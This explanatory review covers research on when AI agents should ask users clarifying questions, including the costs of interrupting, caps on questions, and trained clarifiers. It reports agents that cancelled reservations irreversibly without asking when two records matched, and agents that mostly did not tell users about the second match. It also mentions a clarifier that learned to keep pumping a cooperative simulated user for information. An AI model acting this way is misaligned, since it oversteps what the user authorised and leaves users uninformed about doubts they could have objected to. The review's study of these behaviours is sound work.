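A final check before an irreversible step can catch a missing fact, but only if something reveals that it is missing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as canceling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two reservations matched. When the search showed one reservation and a count of two, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second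 record and never went ahead. But when the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, those three models went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs.

More caution doesn't solve that problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent has no way to look up whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. Telling the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorized cut the rate at which they acted without asking from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count, but it also made them hesitate more when there was only one reservation.

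Making the action reversible helps only if the user learns about the doubt in time to object. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to restore what they had canceled. Twelve acted when the search count showed a second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second match in at most half of the runs where they acted.

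## What questions cost the user

The calculations so far have treated the cost of a question as a single number, such as 0.5 points of plan quality, but that number covers several different costs. The agent may have to wait for a reply. The dispatcher has to stop other work, read the question, answer it and then return to what they were doing. They may come to trust the agent less, or have to reveal something private, and somebody pays for the extra model calls. Researchers have measured some of these costs in minutes and others on rating scales, which makes them hard to add up.

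### Waiting for a reply

Suppose the delivery agent needs 40 minutes to calculate routes for the whole depot. It isn't sure about one driver's hours, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case it will have to run the calculation again. Guessing therefore adds 12 minutes on average. If the dispatcher takes 25 minutes to reply and the agent can do nothing in the meantime, asking adds 25 minutes, so guessing is quicker.

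Asking causes almost no delay if the agent has 25 minutes of other work, such as checking addresses. Asking and not asking break even when it has 13 minutes of other work, because it then sits idle for the remaining 12.

The agent can also send the question and immediately start calculating from its guess. Seven times in ten, the reply confirms the guess and the agent loses no time. Otherwise it abandons the run after 25 minutes and starts again, so the expected delay is 7.5 minutes. If the agent can discard the early work, this saves it only 4.5 minutes on average compared with guessing without asking, and it takes up the dispatcher's attention every time. Unless the vans are waiting, the dispatcher's time is probably worth more than the agent's.

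Asking becomes more attractive when the agent can put several questions in one message. Suppose several facts are missing, each guess independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, and one rerun at the end fixes all the mistakes. The dispatcher takes 25 minutes to answer a message, however many questions it contains, and the agent has no other work. The table shows the expected delay in minutes.

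| Missing facts | Guess them all | Ask in one message | Ask one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 30.4 | 25 | 100 |

When three or more facts are missing, asking for them all in one message is quicker than guessing, even if the agent does nothing while it waits for a reply. It also interrupts the dispatcher once instead of three or four times. The advantage shrinks if the dispatcher puts off answering a long list, or if the agent finds the gaps at different times and has to hold its first question until it has the last.

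The 25 minutes in this example is invented, and real figures are scarce. The closest come from *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007), which logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. The employees switched to their chat program within 15 seconds of 71% of chat alerts and took almost nine minutes on average for the rest. They switched to email within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts and took seven and a half minutes on average for the rest. These figures show when people looked at a message, which may be well before they answered it, and none of the messages came from an AI agent. None of the studies discussed here measured how long real users take to answer an agent's question, although the comparison depends on it.

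### Interruption and the return to other work

The busy executive in the LHAW tests was only a note in the agent's prompt, so the evidence on how interruptions affect people comes from older research on office work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing if it was low, asked if it was moderate, and opened the calendar if it was high. Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds should change with the user's situation, since an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else.

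Horvitz also collected data from several users and found that they wanted more time to read a long message than a short one before being offered help, so LookOut waited a few seconds before making its offers. If the user didn't respond, it withdrew the question. But the paper is about design, and Horvitz didn't test whether LookOut's default cost values, which users could change, matched the real burden on them.

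*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured the burden of interruptions. In the study, 48 people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager and answered three sets of 12 emails. They worked through one set undisturbed, but during the other two a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question about personnel or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

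Participants took 22.8 minutes to handle the emails without interruptions and between 20 and 21 minutes when interrupted by questions, not counting the time spent on the questions. The interrupted participants wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors. But on a 20-point scale, their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Questions about personnel raised stress and frustration about as much as questions about hot dogs, so an agent can't assume that relevant questions are harmless. This paper is sometimes cited for the popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption, but it doesn't contain that figure.

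The timing of an interruption affects how people feel about it. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 16 students edited documents, summarized video clips and searched the web while a full-screen news quiz occasionally covered their work. Some quizzes appeared between steps, such as just after a student corrected a spelling mistake, and others appeared in the middle of a step. Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best. (The paper's introduction instead describes a 56% reduction from worst to best, which would be a larger difference.) Students also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. The study found no effect of timing on how long the tasks took, but with only 16 people it could have missed a small one.

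A delivery agent usually can't see what the dispatcher is doing, so it can't pick the best moment to ask. Unless the answer is urgent, it can leave the question where the dispatcher will find it between jobs.

Iqbal and Horvitz's logs suggest much larger losses. After an email alert, employees spent an average of nine and a half minutes in their email and other programs before returning to any of the windows they had left. After a chat alert, the average was eight minutes. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to settle back into the earlier task. Not all of this time can be attributed to the alerts, because employees often did other useful things on the way back, some would have taken a break anyway, and the study had no comparison period without alerts. The times also varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

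The two studies are easier to reconcile if most of the disruption comes from what people do after the interruption. Mark's participants had to answer the supervisor and go straight back to their emails, but a dispatcher who opens the inbox to answer one question may stay to read six other messages. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible, so a question in a small panel beside the dispatcher's work may disrupt it less than one that covers it.

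### Reading and answering

People will answer quite a few questions if the questions help them find what they want. In an online experiment reported in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

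People using a search engine have less reason to cooperate. For some searches, Microsoft's Bing shows a clarifying question with up to five clickable answers above the results. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) draws on more than 74 million such cases. Tavakoli et al. report that in one large dataset of search clarifications, only about 17% of search-question pairs drew any positive engagement. A user who ignores such a question loses only the time it takes to glance at it, because the results are already there. Ignoring a question sets the user back much more when an agent stops work until it gets an answer.

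Poor clarifying questions can leave users worse off than no questions at all. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web search tasks, such as planning a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Poor questions lowered both search performance and satisfaction, though a good question afterwards partly made up for this. People did best, and finished sooner, when the system showed only the good questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) reports that even questions of middling quality did harm, and that people might be better off without them.

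These results suggest that some questions burden users much more than others, whereas most of the formulas and benchmarks described earlier assign every question the same penalty. But a searcher loses little by skipping a question and trying another search, so someone whose agent is about to send out the vans might forgive a clumsy question more readily than a searcher would.

### Trust, and too much of it

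Pu and colleagues warn that too many questions reduce trust in the agent. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), the most detailed recent experiment with real users, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found a different problem. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and half got the recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

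People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. They also spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group, and reported less need to double-check.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
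| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The gap in acceptance between sound and flawed recommendations was similar in the two groups, at 22 and 24 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more accepting of both kinds, rather than worse at telling them apart. This greater acceptance would matter less if questions also made the recommendations more accurate, but Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of flaws in advance, so their study can't show whether they do.

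People were least careful about the topics they had discussed. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation whose flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves and respected that choice, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed one within a week. Similarly, a dispatcher who has just told the agent about a driver's hours might not notice that the new route overloads the driver's van.

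The recommendations also reflected people's answers, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people were less careful because of the conversation or because the recommendations fit them better. Two easy questions are also too few to test the warning from Pu and colleagues. An assistant that asked ten questions might well lose some of that goodwill.

### Private facts and model calls

The delivery driver has to be back by 10:00 because of a dentist's appointment, but the agent needs only the time. If it asks when each driver has to be back, the dispatcher can answer without mentioning the dentist. If it asks why this driver can't work later, it collects a fact about the health of someone who isn't in the conversation. The dispatcher can't take the answer back, and the driver loses some privacy whether or not the answer changes the route. None of the studies discussed here measures this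 loss, which has no obvious unit.

Model calls are much easier to count than demands on the user's attention. REVOIR, for example, simulates 25 replies before deciding whether to ask a question. These simulations use computing time and money but none of the user's attention. A wrong guess also uses model calls if the agent has to redo the job.

### What deployed agents do

The best field data come from Anthropic's early 2026 study of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

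Clarifying a vague request was only the third most common reason Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and in 11% to get approval for an action. When users interrupted, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions probably supplied facts the agent should have asked for.

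Experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer to step in when something looks wrong rather than approve everything in advance. This doesn't show that they dislike clarifying questions, because asking for permission is different from asking for a missing fact.

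Anthropic's post does not report how long users took to reply to questions, how often they ignored them, or whether the answers improved the work. The length of the turns gives a hint about reply times. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the screen when it ended. But about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and by then many users would have moved on to something else. A question at the end of a long turn is therefore likely to wait longer for an answer and to interrupt the user more.

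There is also little evidence about how the burden builds up over time. According to a later Anthropic report, average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week. But half of the participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues finished within 17 minutes, which is too soon to learn whether questions that seem thoughtful at first become irritating over a week of use.

### The case against asking

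One argument against asking is that agents can infer much of what users leave out. Liu and colleagues judged that a coding agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues unexpectedly gives some support to the case against asking. For people who got no questions, the program picked each unstated preference at random, yet they asked for a different option on grounds of taste after only 19% of its recommendations. With two questions per recommendation, the figure was 11%, which works out to about 25 questions for each request avoided.

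This is a good argument against asking about minor preferences, but it hardly applies to facts like the 10:00 limit, where one of the options leads to a plan nobody can carry out. The participants also weren't spending their own money, so they may have settled for earbuds they would never have bought.

A related argument is that people find it easier to correct a draft than to answer an abstract question. LookOut applied this principle by filling in an appointment for the user to edit. When it couldn't work out the day, it opened the calendar to the right week. Even a wrong guess usually left the user close to the right place.

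But a draft helps only if the user spots what is wrong with it. Even with no questions to make them less careful, and with the requirements on the screen beside the recommendation, participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted 39% of the flawed recommendations unchanged. They described the actual flaw in only 38% of cases. Questions can also be concrete. The ones in that study offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, and only 17% of the people who answered them thought that doing so took extra effort. The fairest test would give the same users a draft in one condition and a question in the other, but none of the studies discussed here did that.

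Critics also object that questions hand back work the user wanted to delegate, which is sometimes true. When Claude Code stops to offer a choice between two approaches, the user may care about the choice or may have hoped never to think about it, and Anthropic's figures don't separate the two cases. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

Questions can still reduce the user's total work. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation. The comparison left out the time they spent answering, but they saved time overall if each of the two questions took less than 23 seconds. However, they should have spent part of that saved time checking.

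The last objection is that users may not know the answer, or may get it wrong. In the 2020 product-search experiment, 12% to 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. Suppose the dispatcher is wrong about the driver's hours 15% of the time, whether or not there is a limit. If the chance of a limit is 20%, the value of asking falls from 1.4 to 0.83. That is still more than the 0.5 penalty for interrupting, but a question that was only just worth asking would no longer be worth asking. Letting the dispatcher answer "I don't know" would prevent some of these mistakes, because the agent could then send the split route or ask the driver instead.

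## What happens when the number of questions is capped

A limit on questions protects the user from too many interruptions without anyone having to estimate how disruptive each one is. The dispatcher could allow the delivery agent two questions a morning and let it choose which two. Whether that is a good rule depends on how much worse the routes get. Several studies from 2026 measured this by running the same agents under different limits.

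### Kinds of limit

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues use a hard cap, which is a fixed maximum number of questions for each task. The agent can ask fewer.

A cap on the average number of questions lets the agent save questions from easy tasks for hard ones. With an average of one question per morning, the delivery agent could ask nothing from Monday to Thursday and five questions on Friday. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, train a coding model under this kind of cap but don't enforce it after training, so the cap doesn't guarantee a limit on any particular morning.

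A penalty for each question works like the value-of-information rule and sets no maximum. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), for example, asking earns a higher reward than answering directly only if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty. Researchers usually add a hard cap as well. The self-play paper limits the number of questions, Dong and colleagues stop their agent at a set maximum, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow ten questions per conversation and also penalize long messages.

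The weakest limit is an instruction to ask sparingly. Zhang and colleagues reminded the agent that questions take up the user's time and told it to check its other sources first, but imposed no penalty if it ignored the instruction.

These limits also count different things. Suppose the delivery agent sends one message asking when the driver has to be back, how many crates the van holds and whether its cooling works. Zhang and colleagues count this message as one question. Rajput and Vogelstein count three, because otherwise an agent could get around the limit by bundling its questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would add no penalty if the message was short enough.

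When Zhang and colleagues limited agents to one message per task, the agents asked far fewer questions, even though they could put several in a message. Without the cap, they sent an average of 2.84 messages per task, containing 5.39 separate questions. With it, they sent 0.84 messages containing 1.74 questions. The cap therefore cut questions by 68%, almost as much as it cut messages (70%). The agents already bundled questions without a cap, and the average number per message rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1.

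### The user-attention cost

Counting treats a useful question and a pointless one as equally burdensome. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a user-attention cost, which charges one unit for each message and adds two surcharges:

cost of a task = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

The sum runs over the agent's optional messages. A language-model judge rates how easy each message is to read and answer (*r*, 0 to 20) and how valuable its question is (*v*, 0 to 10). The judge sees the conversation up to that point but not the user's reply. A question gets a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent doesn't have it and can't look it up.

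Suppose the delivery agent asks, "Does the driver have to be back by a certain time today?" If the judge gives this question 16 for readability and 8 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Now suppose the agent asks how many parcels are on today's list, which the agent could open itself. This question is even easier to read, so the judge gives it 18 for readability, but only 2 for value. It counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 units.

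Every message carries a penalty of 1 to 3 units, so two good questions at 1.4 each add up to a larger penalty than one avoidable question. This result comes from weights that Zhang and colleagues chose in advance, not from any measurement of users' time, though it seems sensible.

To check the attention cost against human judgment, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. For those pairs, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost in 75% of the answers that weren't ties, so the measure reflects more than the number of questions.

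Almost all of that agreement came from the value rating, which alone matched the annotators' choices 73.6% of the time. Readability alone matched 57.3% and the number of words in the questions 56.7%, neither clearly better than chance. But the readability ratings hardly differed within most pairs, so this was a weak test of readability. The 75% also makes the cost measure look somewhat better than it is, because the pairs had to differ by at least half a unit of cost and the annotators only read the conversations, without being interrupted by the questions themselves.

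When two conversations differed in the number of questions, the annotators found the one with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of their answers. This is weak support for any rule that tries to protect users only by capping the number of questions.

### What the caps saved and lost

The main experiment tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service and in online shopping. Each model attempted each task three times. The simulated user opened with a brief goal and answered only what the agent asked. The table shows averages over the models and the four domains, with reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Some figures are calculated from the published differences.

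| Limit on messages | Messages sent | Attention cost (units) | Reward | Share of unlimited reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 2.84 | 4.4 | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The three caps cut attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, and kept 86 to 94% of the reward. On average, reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7, and attention cost fell from 29.5 to 13.7 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale, or from about 4.4 units to 2.1.

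A cap of one question removed half of the 14 points that asking added. Agents kept 86% of the reward under that cap, but they would have kept 72% without asking anything. The last column of the table is therefore a fairer measure of a cap's effect. It may still slightly overstate the benefit of asking, because the run without questions used ordinary agents with their questions blocked. An agent designed to work from good defaults might have scored more than the 35.4 these agents did.

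The savings in the user's attention also look smaller if the count includes exchanges that the company's rules require, such as checking the customer's identity. Each task had between three and four of these, more than the number of optional messages, and the caps did not apply to them. If each required exchange counts as one unit of attention, the three caps reduce the total by 38%, 27% and 17%.

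The extra reward per extra unit of attention fell as the cap rose to three, then levelled off when the cap was removed. A cap of one added 5.8 points per unit. Raising the cap to two added 3.3 points per extra unit, raising it to three added 1.7, and removing it added 1.8. A cap of one is therefore best for a user who would give up five points of reward to save one unit of attention. A cap of two is best for a user who would give up two or three points, and no cap is best for one who would give up only one point.

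However, no single cap suits every kind of work. In online shopping, limiting the agent to one message preserved 93% of the gain from asking, probably because an agent can ask about size, color and price all at once. In the other three domains, the same limit preserved between 20% and 35%. A customer-service problem often has several steps, and the agent may need to look something up before it can work out its second question.

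A cap can even lead agents to ask more questions. Agents in the shopping tasks sent only 1.28 messages on average when they had no limit, and telling them they could ask up to three questions raised the attention cost by 10%. An agent that would have asked one question may ask three if a dispatcher sets the limit at three.

The cap also affected some models much more than others. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.5 without questions, 74.3 with a cap of three and 74.4 with no cap, so the cap barely changed its score. Grok 4.3 scored 42.4, 49.2 and 57.0 under the same conditions, so the cap removed more than half of its gain from asking. Models that asked more did not necessarily gain more. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 messages per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9.

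When one unit of attention is valued at three points of reward, the three models that gained the most reward per unit of attention did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one. This suggests allowing more questions to the agents that ask best. The rule is slightly awkward because the agents that most need a limit would waste whatever questions it allowed them.

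### Instructions and reviews instead of caps

Agents responded only slightly when told to ask sparingly. Attention cost fell by 16%, and reward fell to 47.0. A cap of three questions reduced attention cost by more than twice as much, and reward fell by only another 0.4 points.

A gate that chose which questions to let through based on their value of information did worse. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method by Dong and colleagues. In customer service, the gate raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward from 49.4 to 47.4.

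The gate's design explains some of this. It scored each question by how much the answer would raise the probability of the model's best guess about the user's needs, but it did not estimate how much the answer would improve the result. The score is therefore closer to a measure of uncertainty than to a true value of information. The gate also set a low bar, rejecting outright only 18% of the proposed questions in a sample of reviews from three GPT models and replacing another 37% with questions of its own. Among the questions it approved, its scores did not correlate with the judge's ratings of their value.

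In a follow-up with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues gave gated agents the same hard caps on questions as ordinary agents. The gated agents asked about as many questions but earned 4.5 fewer points, so the models chose questions better without the gate. This is evidence against only one adaptation of the method, with one threshold, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have tested the method in its original setting. But it supports the earlier suspicion that language models' estimates are the weak part of the value-of-information rule.

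Checking each question against a memory before asking it worked better. A second call to the model compared the question with a stored record of everything the user had said and a summary of what the tools had found. This check could approve, rewrite or block the question. Averaged over the three caps, it reduced attention cost by a further 13%, from 13.7 to 12.0 on the paper's scale, while reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9.

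The review removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below and only 5% of those rated 8 or above. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions at about the same rate. The review added an average of 1.8 model calls and about eight seconds per task, which most users would probably accept in exchange for fewer pointless questions.

But the loss of 0.8 points means the review mostly helped agents ask less. Agents with the review earned only 0.2 points more reward than ordinary capped agents that used the same amount of attention, a difference well within the margin of error. The judge's ratings of the questions improved more clearly. A second judge, from another model family, found a much smaller improvement, but its ratings also agreed less with people's.

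In the shopping tasks, the review also often blocked a question about the shopper's size because the product page listed the available sizes, even though the page didn't show which size the shopper wanted. When Zhang and colleagues required a specific reason for each block, reward on these tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2 for three GPT models. They used this change only for shopping because it seemed to lower reward in preliminary runs on retail tasks.

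Asking too many questions was the smaller problem in the shopping tasks. Each shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no question limit discovered only 31% of them. Those agents needed to ask about more of the requirements, whether or not they sent more messages.

### Caps on a research task

Zhang and colleagues also tried caps of one to eight clarifying questions on a research task, with five models and 559 test questions. The user remembered 2 to 20 clues about the thing they wanted to find but gave only two vague ones at first. The agent had to search a fixed collection of documents and could ask the user for more clues, which usually came one at a time.

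| Method | Correct answers | Attention cost (0-to-100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit set by the experiment | 32.7% | 19.0 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 31.7% | 15.8 |
| Value-of-information gate | 32.3% | 18.4 |
| Caps of one to eight, averaged | 29.6% | 16.0 |
| The same caps with memory review | 28.7% | 15.1 |

Here the instruction did better than the caps, with slightly lower cost and a reward two points higher. The comparison is rough because it averages tight caps with loose ones. The cost of 19.0 is about 2.9 units, and every question costs at least one unit, so agents with no limit asked fewer than three questions per task on average. Caps of five or more would rarely have limited them.

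Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hard caps are better everywhere. The shopping agent could collect several facts with one message, but in the research task each question usually brought one clue, so a tight cap limited how much the agent could learn.

### A clarifier trained on information gain

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, raised the cap much further. It left the main agent unchanged and added a second, much smaller model called a clarifier. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one short question or asks nothing.

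They trained the clarifier on retail tasks by rewarding questions that made the user's true goal easier to predict. Before the question, the program measures the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a written statement of the goal. It measures the same thing again after the question and answer. The reward is

average log-probability of the goal after the exchange − average log-probability before it

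In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a gift card. When the clarifier asked how they would pay, the customer named the card, and the average rose from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. When it asked the customer to confirm that they still wanted the exchange, the average fell slightly and the reward was −0.05, which is lower than the zero it gets for asking nothing.

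For each situation in training, the clarifier writes several candidate questions and a simulated user answers each one. Training then makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. Deng and colleagues had to make the simulated user strict. With a cooperative one, the clarifier soon learned to keep asking whether there was any more information, because the user would then reveal more of the goal.

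The reward does not penalize taking up the user's time. It discourages pointless questions only because they tend to make the goal slightly harder to predict. Even so, the trained clarifier asked only about 1.2 questions per task on average across five agents. The agents' average success rate on retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with almost no increase in total steps.

Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of clarifications in separate runs, using what they call forced sampling. Average success rose from about 15% with no clarifier to over 21% at intermediate caps, then levelled off or fell as the cap grew further, most clearly on the airline tasks.

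The total number of steps did not rise or fall steadily as the cap increased. It was 24.2 with no clarifier and 22.1 with a cap of two, which brought no gain in success. It then rose to 26.5 with a cap of six, fell to 23.6 with a cap of 16, and rose to 25.1 beyond that. Deng and colleagues explain each change separately, suggesting that a few questions are too few to resolve the request, that a moderate number prevents wasted actions, and that too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent. That is possible, but because the number of steps changes direction three times, the differences could also be mostly noise.

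The tests were small, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The average gives each domain equal weight, so one airline task changes it by one percentage point. Six airline tasks could account for the whole rise from 15% to 21%.

The 21% peak is also higher than it should be if questions help only by supplying missing facts. In another test with the same starting score, the agent succeeded 18% of the time when the user stated the complete goal at the start. Deng and colleagues argue that agents may handle information better when it arrives in pieces. The 21% could also be partly luck. Either way, testing an agent that fails about four-fifths of its tasks with full information isn't a very good way to find the right number of questions.

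### A ranking that depends on the allowance

Huang, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Clarify-Then-Search* that the number of questions can change which model looks best. Their benchmark has 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They removed details such as the time period or place from each query. A model asks one, two or three questions about the shortened query, and a simulated user answers from the full version, or replies "unknown" if the answer isn't there. Another model then rewrites the query, and the same search agent, WebDancer, researches it in every test.

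The score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted share of facts recovered from an earlier WebDancer run on the full query. Without any questions, the score was 19.4.

| Model asking the questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
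| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

The first question added 4.9 points on average, the second 2.1 and the third 0.5. GPT-5.2 ranked first when allowed one question but sixth of seven when allowed three, while ERNIE rose from fourth to first. Huang and colleagues suggest that models do well with one question if they find the most valuable gap immediately, and with three if they ask about several different gaps.

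ERNIE's move into first place with three questions is uncertain. It leads by 1.2 points, and the margins of error on the one-question gains are about 1.5 points either way. ERNIE also simulated the user, rewrote the queries, extracted the reference facts and judged the results. Huang and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT and Claude and got the same order for GPT-5.2, ERNIE and the run without questions, but only for the one-question condition, where ERNIE wasn't in the lead. It is safer to conclude that the gap between the strong and weak models nearly closed, since the spread across the seven models fell from four points with one question to two points with three.

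The cap in this benchmark is also a minimum, because the model must write exactly one, two or three questions, even when fewer would be enough. It writes them all before seeing any answers, so it can't stop early or base the second question on the first reply.

### Why extra questions add less

One likely reason for diminishing returns is that agents ask their most useful question first. The delivery agent asks about the 10:00 limit, then about the van, and by the third question has only the order of two stops left to settle. This explanation fits the customer-service results well, but it is incomplete, because some facts are useful only in combination, and in those cases the second answer helps more than the first.

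Average success rates can also show diminishing returns on extra questions when no single task does. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and can solve each one only if it gets every answer that task needs. Fifty tasks need one answer, 30 need two and 20 need three. The agent solves 50 tasks with a cap of one question, 80 with a cap of two and all 100 with a cap of three. The gains of 50, 30 and 20 look like diminishing returns. But in the tasks that need three answers, the first two don't help without the third, so an agent that stopped at two questions because the third seemed to add little would fail all 20.

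If the flattening comes from the mix of tasks, a cap on the average number of questions per task would be better than the same small cap on every task, because the agent could save questions for the hard ones. Rajput and Vogelstein also found that gains levelled off as the budget grew, at an average of about one question per task. None of these studies compared an average cap with a fixed cap on the same tasks.

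Bundling several questions into one message makes the first message look especially productive. Under a cap of one, the agents' messages contained about two questions each, so what was counted as the first question was often two questions.

Extra questions also help only if they get useful answers and the agent uses them well. The simulated user in *Clarify-Then-Search* answered "unknown" to many questions, and Huang and colleagues think that extra questions help mainly by raising the chance of getting at least one real answer. But with three questions instead of one, GPT-5.2 got at least one real answer for 81% of the queries, up from 38%, and its score fell slightly. Either the extra answers must have been about details that mattered little, or the rewriting and search didn't make good use of them. Allowing more questions also doesn't help an agent that can't solve the problem even when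 it has all the facts.

Finally, extra questions might do harm by filling the conversation with irrelevant text, as Deng and colleagues suggest. Their evidence is that success declined at high caps, but this decline has other possible causes. A direct test would add the same amount of irrelevant text without asking the user anything, and check whether success still fell.

### What a real user could change

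All these results come from simulated users, and how much a cap reduces performance depends heavily on how those users behave. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 60 customer-service tasks. With the reserved user from the main experiment, a cap of one question reduced the share of tasks completed from 78% to 58%. With the benchmark's original instructions, which made the user more forthcoming, the same cap reduced the share only from 88% to 86%. A cap does little damage if the user volunteers most of what the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the two users is more realistic.

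Real users might also adapt to the cap. A dispatcher who knows that the agent can ask only one question may write a fuller request, and the cap would then do less harm than it did in these experiments. Or the dispatcher may answer that question carelessly, and the agent couldn't ask a second one to catch the mistake. Simulated users follow the same instructions whatever the cap is, so experiments with them can't measure either effect.

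The simulated users in these experiments don't get tired, and their tenth answer is as prompt and accurate as their first. This should make high question limits look better than they would be with people. If the benefit of extra questions levels off even under these conditions, it would probably level off sooner with a busy dispatcher.

A limit that works in one study can't simply be carried over to another, because the studies count different things. Three messages in the customer-service tasks can hold six or more questions, while three questions in *Clarify-Then-Search* cover one detail each. Deng and colleagues cap only the clarifier, so the main agent can still ask the customer questions when the cap is zero. Their finding that two clarifications achieved nothing therefore doesn't contradict the finding that one message produced half of the gain from asking.

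For the delivery agent, a cap of two messages would be a reasonable start, as long as the dispatcher doesn't mind two related questions in one message. The cap should probably not apply to a question asked just before an irreversible step, where refusing a question could do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues made part of this exception. Their caps didn't count confirmations that the company's rules required before a consequential action.

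## Getting agents to ask better through prompts and training

A cap limits how often an agent interrupts the dispatcher, but it doesn't make the agent better at choosing what to ask. Many models also ask too rarely. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to require questions in their main comparison because most models would otherwise have asked none. Developers can try to change this with better instructions, a second agent that looks for missing facts, or further training.

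### Why models guess

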